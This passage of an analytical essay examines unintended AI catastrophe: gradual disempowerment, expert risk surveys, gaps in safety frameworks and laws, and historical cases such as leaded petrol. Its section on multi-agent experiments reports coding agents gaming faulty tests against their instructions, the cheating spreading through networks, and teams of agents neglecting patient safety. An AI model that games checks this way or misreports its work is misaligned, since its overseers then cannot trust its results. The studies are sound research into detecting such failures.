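*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might come to hand over that power. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The paper argues that a more important reason is that economies and governments can't function without human work and thought.

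For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to paying for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people can buy things because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments have had a reason to educate citizens and extend their rights because they needed them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do either. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, that limit on destructive ideologies disappears.

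Nobody has to want this outcome. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. The winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people with AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers have even more reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, for these reasons, people might be unable to stop the process even if they noticed it.

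They describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. Only the severe outcome clearly involves mass deaths, although it could count as comparable damage to society if nearly everyone permanently lost their influence.

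Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but asks why people would lose their wealth. People own the companies and the computers, so the income would go to them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. That would make a few people extremely rich but would not disempower everyone. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power. There are few of them, and if their AI systems were truthful, they would get plenty of warning. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though developers had solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He thinks people could also deal with a gradual problem as it emerged.

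Kulveit replied that owning something on paper is not the same as controlling it, because property rights depend on a government to enforce them. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, although the King has almost no say in how much they collect or how the money is spent. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power through subtle drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. This fair correction makes the history look more like a takeover than Kulveit suggested.

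Davidson's main point is a better objection to the idea that everyone loses power than to the idea that there would be a catastrophe. If he is right and a few thousand people own nearly everything, billions of others would have no work to withhold and little to offer a government, and their survival would depend on the owners' goodwill. Feeding them would be cheap in such a rich economy, so mass starvation is far from inevitable. But people who lost their savings could no longer fall back on finding a job, as they usually can today.

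Davidson also tried to write his own, stronger version of the argument, in which hundreds of companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but waste most of what they produce on worthless goals. People keep using them because even a tiny return beats being left behind, and they adopt beliefs that excuse it. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought anything so extreme was unlikely.

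Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in reality, people who were losing their jobs and influence would organise, and politicians would compete for their votes. This seems right, and it is the biggest gap in the argument for these scenarios. But resistance does not guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause major social conflict. Resistance is also likely to work best early on, because strikes lose their force once employers can do without the strikers.

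### Accounts that combine several causes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, which arrive in one abrupt event, from "accumulative" ones. As Jedlička summarises her accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly converge until society collapses and can't recover. Harms that are each survivable could in this way combine into a catastrophe. Chin describes the same pattern as a gradual loss of resilience followed by a critical event. A pandemic or a war that a healthy society would have survived might then be enough to cause collapse.

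Bales describes in more detail how society gets weaker. Inequality can cause unrest, which makes governing harder. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people can pay to avoid many problems, so the most powerful people have less reason than others to act. If disinformation spreads, people may not even agree on what is wrong. He suggests three ways this could end: extreme concentration of power, a world in which AI makes the central decisions, or an AI takeover that a healthier society could have resisted.

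Bales calls these endings speculative and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, so he shows that a catastrophe is possible without estimating its probability. He also uses a different threshold for catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which a permanent dictatorship could bring about without a million deaths. Several of the harms on his list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are designed capabilities. If terrorists with AI help exhausted a government already struggling with unemployment, it would be hard to say which kind of risk had caused the collapse.

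Critch and Russell's taxonomy classifies AI risks by who is responsible. Under diffusion of responsibility, it includes a story about companies that automate their management and then trade mostly with each other. The companies become too complicated for regulators to understand, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need. The story describes a complete route to human extinction without malice, which makes it more explicit than most accounts of side effects. It is also easy to doubt, because it requires governments to keep failing to act as the damage becomes more obvious.

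Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into those that start in existing social conditions, those that start in the AI systems, and feedback loops between the two. This helps trace causes, because the same fault may do little damage in a society with strong institutions and a lot in one without them. The results Kilian describes, such as loss of trust, shifts in power and weaker human decision-making, are serious harms, but they would need further steps, of the kind Kasirzadeh and Bales propose, to become a catastrophe.

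### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test parts of these arguments by putting AI agents in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents had to write code, but one test for each problem was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

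When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats still cheated themselves. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Over three further rounds, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

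This is good evidence that the failures of similar agents are not independent, and the calculation about the ten hospitals depends on whether they are. It also supports Christiano's worry about targets. Of 68 lone agents told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. But the cheating did not spread everywhere. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

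*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies of it, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. Both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because catching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and money.

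Teams of agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

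Srinivasan and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These differences explained 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker for the recommender. This is a small-scale example, with a known cause, of the diffusion of responsibility that Critch and Russell describe. A fairly easy fix, giving one agent authority over safety and having the manager write a safety document, brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent in most cases. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

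Agents that serve different people have more reason to get in each other's way. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios, each tried both with one agent acting for everybody and with a separate agent for each person. The separate agents could message each other. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost the slot got a new one.

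| Shared resource | Claude Opus 5, one agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, one agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

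Although these tasks resemble the case of the ten firms, the agents mostly failed for other reasons. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four people to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message appeared in its conversation. The ten firms harm each other despite understanding their situation perfectly, so better instructions would not help them. In the clinic task, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, which was higher than a single agent had achieved.

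The experiments support the claim that groups of current AI agents can fail in ways that a single agent does not. They provide much less evidence about whether such failures would grow into a catastrophe. The groups worked on small tasks, and nobody outside could step in, switch the agents off or change the rules, as people would probably try to do in a real emergency. None of the experiments provides evidence about whether a government would keep looking after citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

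## How much attention does each kind of risk receive?

How much attention side effects receive compared with designed capabilities depends on the measure. Researchers' lists of risks give side effects at least as much space. Experts who estimate probabilities give slightly higher ones to designed capabilities. The rules that companies and legislators have written to prevent catastrophes focus far more heavily on designed capabilities, and most would not apply to a million deaths that happened slowly and that nobody intended. The complaint that research on AI catastrophe is preoccupied with weapons, hacking and takeover and neglects slower routes to disaster therefore fits these rules better than it fits the lists or the probability estimates.

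### Lists of risks

The largest count comes from *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks that a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions extracted from published classifications. The 2025 edition has 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The team recorded how each document presented the intent behind each risk, and found that 34% were intentional, 35% were unintentional and 31% were unclear. In the 2026 edition, which has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, the shares of intentional and unintentional risks are both 35%.

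The two categories are about equal in size, but they don't match designed capabilities and side effects. The team counts any expected harm as intentional, so the intentional category includes side effects that people foresee and tolerate, such as air pollution from a company's data centres. Many of the other intentional risks, such as plagiarism and scams, are far too small to count as catastrophes.

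The breakdown by subject is more informative. These figures are from the 2025 edition.

| Subject | Share of all risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 5% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency | 3% | 33% |
| Centralisation of power | 4% | 41% |
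| Inequality and worse jobs | 3% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 4% | 38% |
| Competition between developers | 1% | 21% |
| Interactions among many AI systems | 3% | 5% |

The three subjects closest to designed capabilities are weapons, dangerous capabilities and AI with its own goals, which together make up 16% of the risks. The other seven subjects are closer to side effects and make up 22%. This sorting is rough, since people can centralise power on purpose, but it gives no sign that these lists leave out side effects. The main exception is interactions among many AI systems, which appear in only 5% of the documents, rising to 7% in the 2026 edition. This gap is serious because correlated failures and the problems of AI teams fall under this subject.

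Counting how often a risk is mentioned is a poor way to measure the effort spent on it, because a risk can be listed in one sentence but testing for it can take months, as it did with the Zero Energy cyber range.

The totals also depend on how finely each author divides the subject. An author who splits bias into ten types and mentions bioweapons once makes bias look ten times as prominent. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new documents added about 600 categories of risk in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 that December.

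The team wanted broad classifications, so it also excluded documents about a single category of risk, which leaves out a lot of research. A report on AI and bioweapons would not qualify, however much work went into it, and neither would *Gradual Disempowerment*. The risks that do qualify all count equally, so a risk such as plagiarism has the same weight as a pandemic. The team acknowledges in the 2026 edition that it could not record how likely or severe each risk is.

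Measuring effort would require adding up the money, staff and computing time that go into each kind of risk. A handful of studies give the impression of a gap in effort that the lists don't show. Hong and colleagues tested a designed capability with people in a real laboratory, whereas most of the experiments on groups of AI agents were small simulations.

### What experts expect

In 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published a survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. The options included takeover by a superintelligent system, both of the failures that Christiano described, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, no scenario stood out, and many gave substantial weight to causes not on the list. Even in 2021, the people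 who worried most about AI did not agree that the danger came mainly from designed capabilities.

Five years later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi survey, in which people answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

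The study used the 24 types of risk in the MIT repository, and the experts gave probabilities only for the types they knew about. For each one, they divided a total probability of 100% among five levels of harm it might cause over the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

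The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for eight of the risks, with the number of experts in each area.

| Risk | Experts | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
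| False information | 71 | 12.8% | under 10% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | over 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | over 10% | 11% |

Without new safeguards, designed capabilities rank highest, by a small and uncertain margin. The 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and centralisation of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. Across all levels of harm, the five most severe risks have nearly equal average scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. They include competition between developers, centralisation of power and false information.

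With practical safeguards, the lead almost disappears. Only five risks stay above 10%, and three of them are environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. Perhaps the experts think that companies can do a lot about weapons and hacking at a reasonable cost, but that nobody can do the same for inequality. Many of them support this explanation in their comments by blaming lasting features of the economy, such as the largest AI companies' existing advantages. The higher numbers may also have had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these explanations.

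The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and failures that nobody intended, so part of the 21.5% belongs with accidents. It also overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit under either, so adding the two figures would count some catastrophes twice.

Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert, whatever their field, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Their concern appears to be spread across different kinds of risk.

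### How far to trust the numbers

The probabilities are extremely high. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the numbers in this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Even so, the estimates look too high. They came from specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a track record, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. Experts who agree to take a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although for a far worse catastrophe, with hundreds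 of millions of deaths.

Any exaggeration is likely to be uneven, which would distort the comparison between risks. Different people rated each risk. The figure for environmental harm, for example, comes from 34 environmental specialists, who may be especially worried about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social trend, which would raise the figures for designed capabilities. The five-year limit also tilts the comparison toward designed capabilities, since something like gradual disempowerment could take decades.

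The financial threshold probably makes it easier for side effects to count as catastrophic. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so preventing a million deaths would be worth over $10 trillion, more than 100 times the study's threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had planned to use $10 billion, but raised the figure after a trial run because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. An expert who expected AI's use of electricity to do $100 billion of damage by 2030 could call it catastrophic without expecting many people to die. One comment on environmental harm was that large models would continue to "consume energy, cause resource pressure", which is true but describes far less harm than a million deaths.

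These biases skew the results in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The study is good evidence that experts take both kinds of risk seriously, but weak evidence about which is more likely to kill a million people.

### Two cases to test the rules

Rules are easier to compare than opinions because their wording determines what a developer has to look for. Two hypothetical cases show the limits of each rule.

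In the weapon case, someone uses an AI model to make a pathogen, releases it, and kills a million people within a year.

In the slow case, 500 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice. Its advice is generally good but slightly too reassuring, so some people see a doctor too late. Each year this causes one extra death for every 5,000 users. That is 100,000 deaths a year and a million in ten years. Nobody intended these deaths, and each one looks like the ordinary death of someone who ignored a symptom.

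### Developers' safety frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, deals with "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Both cases easily meet this threshold.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The ability to help an amateur make a pathogen would meet all five criteria.

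The chatbot might fail at least three of the framework's criteria. Measuring one extra death per 5,000 users would take a very large study, and before release there would be no users to study. The danger isn't clearly new, because people have always received bad medical advice, and it isn't immediate. Nobody can undo the deaths, but if OpenAI corrected the chatbot after two years, it would prevent 800,000 of the million. On the more natural reading of "irreversible", a harm that people can stop partway through doesn't count, so the framework would not cover this one.

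OpenAI narrowed the framework on purpose. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, the company promises "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many harms below the "severe" level, so the framework is not its only protection for users of a medical chatbot. But the framework is the document with capability thresholds that can trigger extra safeguards.

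Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken a similar approach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy initially focused, in 2023, on large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes. In 2025, it set thresholds for models that could help people make CBRN weapons and for models that could automate AI research. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and reasoning that could help a model undermine human control.

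All three companies revise these documents often, but in each of these versions the trigger for action is something the model can do. The weapon case fits that approach well, but the chatbot could kill a million people without any dangerous capability, just by being popular and slightly wrong.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, made this approach a legal duty. It applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk".

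The definition of that term is therefore very important. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI rules, contains the full text. The harm must be foreseeable, and the model must contribute materially to it. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion must be damaged or lost. In addition, the harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

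- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapon case qualifies, unless the model only repeated information that was already public in much the same form. The slow case does not qualify, because each death is a separate event, even though the chatbot causes an average of 274 deaths a day, more than five times the threshold.

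Even if the chatbot's release counted as the single incident, the case would not qualify, because the chatbot did none of the things on the list. It didn't help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and its careless advice does not count as murder.

The list of conduct matters more than the words "single incident". If a flaw in one shared model made hospital systems fail across the country on the same afternoon and 10,000 patients died, that would be a single incident, but it would fall outside the definition because the list doesn't include it. To cover correlated failures, California would have to change the list as well.

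The definition may also miss some designed capabilities. If criminals used a model to attack a power grid and directed every step, the model would arguably have acted under human oversight. A court might decide that supervision by criminals isn't "meaningful", but the text is unclear. An attack that the model carried out alone, as in the Zero Energy test, would fit the definition much better.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

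New York has adopted California's definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which amends the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment added the requirement of a single incident, which the original definition did not spell out.

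Both states also require developers to report certain incidents, but those duties depend partly on the same definition. A developer could comply fully with either law without checking how many deaths its chatbot's medical advice had caused.

This approach is reasonably defensible. Legislators wrote these laws for a new danger from a few companies, and other laws already deal with defective products and bad medical advice. A short list of specific dangers is also easier to enforce than a general duty to prevent harm to society. But laws on defective products work best when an injured person can show what caused the injury, and the families in the slow case would not know that the chatbot was to blame.

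### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, leaves more room for considering side effects. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These four are similar to the risks in the American frameworks.

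But signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and to society as a whole. The code treats speed and irreversibility as signs that a risk may be systemic but requires neither, so a million deaths over ten years could qualify. The main obstacle to qualifying is that a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a slightly weaker chatbot might give equally bad advice. A company also has to identify the risk itself before assessing it, whereas the code names the other four.

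The table summarises how the two cases fare.

| Rule | Pathogen made with AI help | A million deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Covered | Probably not, because the harm is slow and people can stop it |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Covered | Not covered, because no threshold fits |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Covered | Not covered, because no threshold fits |
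| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered | Not covered, because there is no single incident and no listed conduct |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered by name | Possibly, as a further risk to public health |

### A thousand governance documents

Safety frameworks and catastrophe laws are a small part of AI governance. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers used a language model to rate how well each of more than 1,000 laws, proposals and standards from the AGORA archive covered the 24 types of risk.

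The best-covered risks were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks with the least coverage were the welfare of AI systems, interactions among many AI systems, the devaluation of human work and culture, centralisation of power, and environmental harm. An earlier pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, also found the least coverage for AI welfare, interactions among AI systems and the devaluation of human work. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which runs AGORA.)

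This only partly supports the complaint about imbalance. Most of the neglected risks are side effects, including several of the routes to catastrophe that Kulveit and Bales describe. But weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities are not among the five best-covered risks either. Most of those five are familiar problems of product safety and data protection, and the harm an unreliable system does is also usually unintended. In this broader set of documents, legislators seem to focus on risks that existing law already recognises.

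The ranking is only a rough guide. Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law, yet each counts as much as SB 53. The language model also tended to report coverage that wasn't there when a document used governance vocabulary. An older page of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that its high rank is unusable. The researchers were still checking the method in 2026.

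A forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, reaches a similar result with a different method. It scores 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if the instrument leaves the risk out to 3 if it has both rules and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely missing. Companies' voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models. The scores are one person's judgements, but they fit what the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain.

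Socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 76% of the documents in the 2025 edition of the MIT repository, so if legislators overlook these harms, it isn't because researchers failed to mention them. The MIT team suggests that coverage may depend on whether a risk fits established legal ideas and whether technical tools exist to address it. A legislator can require a company to test its model for security flaws before release, but it is much less clear what any one company could do to stop AI from concentrating power, or which agency would check that it had.

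## What does history show about unintended mass harm?

The chatbot that kills a million people over ten years is hypothetical, but people have done harm on that scale before without meaning to. Six well-known cases range from a petrol additive that probably killed millions to a software update that stopped computers for a few days. They can show how unintended harm grows and how people stop it, but not how common it is, because they aren't a random sample.

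### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors (GM) had a powerful new engine that "knocked" because the petrol ignited too early. GM chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to the petrol stopped the knocking. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would build up in busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, although he admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

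About a dozen workers then died making the lead additive, and New York State banned leaded petrol. In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference, which ended after less than seven hours without discussing alternatives. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed the danger. A committee spent seven months studying 252 people and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating. The service never did, and for the next 40 years GM and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, paid for all the research.

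Petrol blended with alcohol was an alternative to leaded petrol. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting using a blend with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel, but after GM invested in lead, he denied that any substitute existed. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol.

Rich countries began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the end of the global phase-out to July 2021, when service stations in Algeria stopped selling the fuel, 99 years after Clark's warning. Lead levels in children's blood fell quickly after each phase-out, but lead stays in the soil, and most of the damage to children's brains is permanent.

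UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The true figure could be very different, because researchers disagree on how many people lead kills. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate of 0.9 million deaths a year from all sources of lead. In 2023, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke alone in 2019. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, their method implies that people with the average lead level in poorer countries are about 50% more likely to die of these diseases, with a 95% interval from 10% to 90%. That figure comes from observational studies, in which the effects of poverty can be mistaken for those of lead.

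The harm lead did to intelligence was too small for parents or teachers to notice in most children. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that lead had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points by 2015, or about 2.6 points per person.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also helped invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928, as a replacement for refrigerants that poisoned people or caught fire. CFCs do neither, and they hardly react with anything near the ground. That stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

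Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974, after companies had been selling CFCs for more than 40 years. The chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, dismissed it as science fiction. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low ozone levels, but the data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors.

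In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and every country eventually joined. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Researchers have no agreed count of the deaths from the ozone loss that did occur, but those deaths are surely a small fraction of the number the world avoided.

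### Arsenic in Bangladesh's wells

Cholera and other diseases from pond and river water used to kill many children in Bangladesh. As *Spatial patterns of fetal loss and infant death in an arsenic-affected area* explains, large campaigns in the 1970s persuaded people to drink instead from tube wells, which are narrow pipes that draw water from 20 to 100 metres underground. This water had fewer germs, but in many places it contained natural arsenic, which has no taste or smell.

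Doctors diagnosed arsenic poisoning from similar wells in neighbouring West Bengal in 1983, but officials did not confirm it in Bangladesh until 1993. A British survey of Bangladeshi groundwater in 1992 tested for many other elements but not arsenic. A villager sued the research council responsible and lost in the House of Lords in 2006.

*Prevalence of Arsenic Exposure from Drinking Water* reports that in 2000, researchers tested all 5,967 wells in one district near Dhaka for arsenic. The wells served 65,876 people. *Quality of Life and Mental Health Status of Arsenic-affected Patients* reports that about 60% of the wells in the district exceeded Bangladesh's limit of 50 micrograms per litre, which is five times the World Health Organization's guideline. *Update of the risk assessment of inorganic arsenic in food* summarises a study of about 116,000 Bangladeshis. Compared with people whose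 wells met the guideline, people whose wells were just above it had a 16% higher death rate from causes other than accidents, and people whose wells had the most arsenic had a rate about 35% higher.

Sara Flanagan and two colleagues estimated in 2012 that water above the national limit killed 24,000 adults a year, and that water between the guideline and the limit might kill another 19,000. At those rates, a million deaths would take 23 to 42 years. The deaths come from cancer, heart disease and infections, which also have other causes, so families usually can't tell whether the well caused a particular death.

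Officials and aid groups tested nearly five million wells and painted the safe ones green and the unsafe red. This correction had its own side effect. The economists Erica Field, Rachel Glennerster and Reshmaan Hussam found in 2011 that child deaths were 27% higher in households with a reason to give up their contaminated wells than in similar households without such a reason, probably because their new water contained more germs. In 2009, about 20 million people were still drinking water that exceeded the national arsenic limit.

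### The Great Leap Forward famine

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward to raise farm and industrial output quickly. The state forced peasants into communes, moved many of them from farming to making steel, and took more of the grain. Between 1959 and 1961, an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people starved to death.

The government's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which ate grain, is the part of this disaster that most clearly counts as a side effect. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how scientists objected from the start because sparrows feed their young insects that eat crops. The biologist Zhu Xi told Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. The campaign went ahead anyway and killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

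Nobody had counted sparrows county by county, so Frank and colleagues used modern sightings and climate data to estimate how suitable each county was for them. Before the campaign, suitability was unrelated to harvests. Afterwards, for each standard deviation of higher suitability, rice yields fell by an extra 5.3% and wheat yields by an extra 8.7%. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to these insects, did not suffer in the same way.

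The government expected better harvests without the birds, so it demanded more grain from the places that had lost most, which made the losses much deadlier. In the half of counties that suited sparrows best, it took 29% of the crop during the campaign and famine years, up from about 22% before. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows led to nearly two million deaths, or between 4% and 12% of the famine's total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. They have no records of insect numbers, so they can't observe the insects' role directly, but the difference between crops is what one would expect if insects were responsible.

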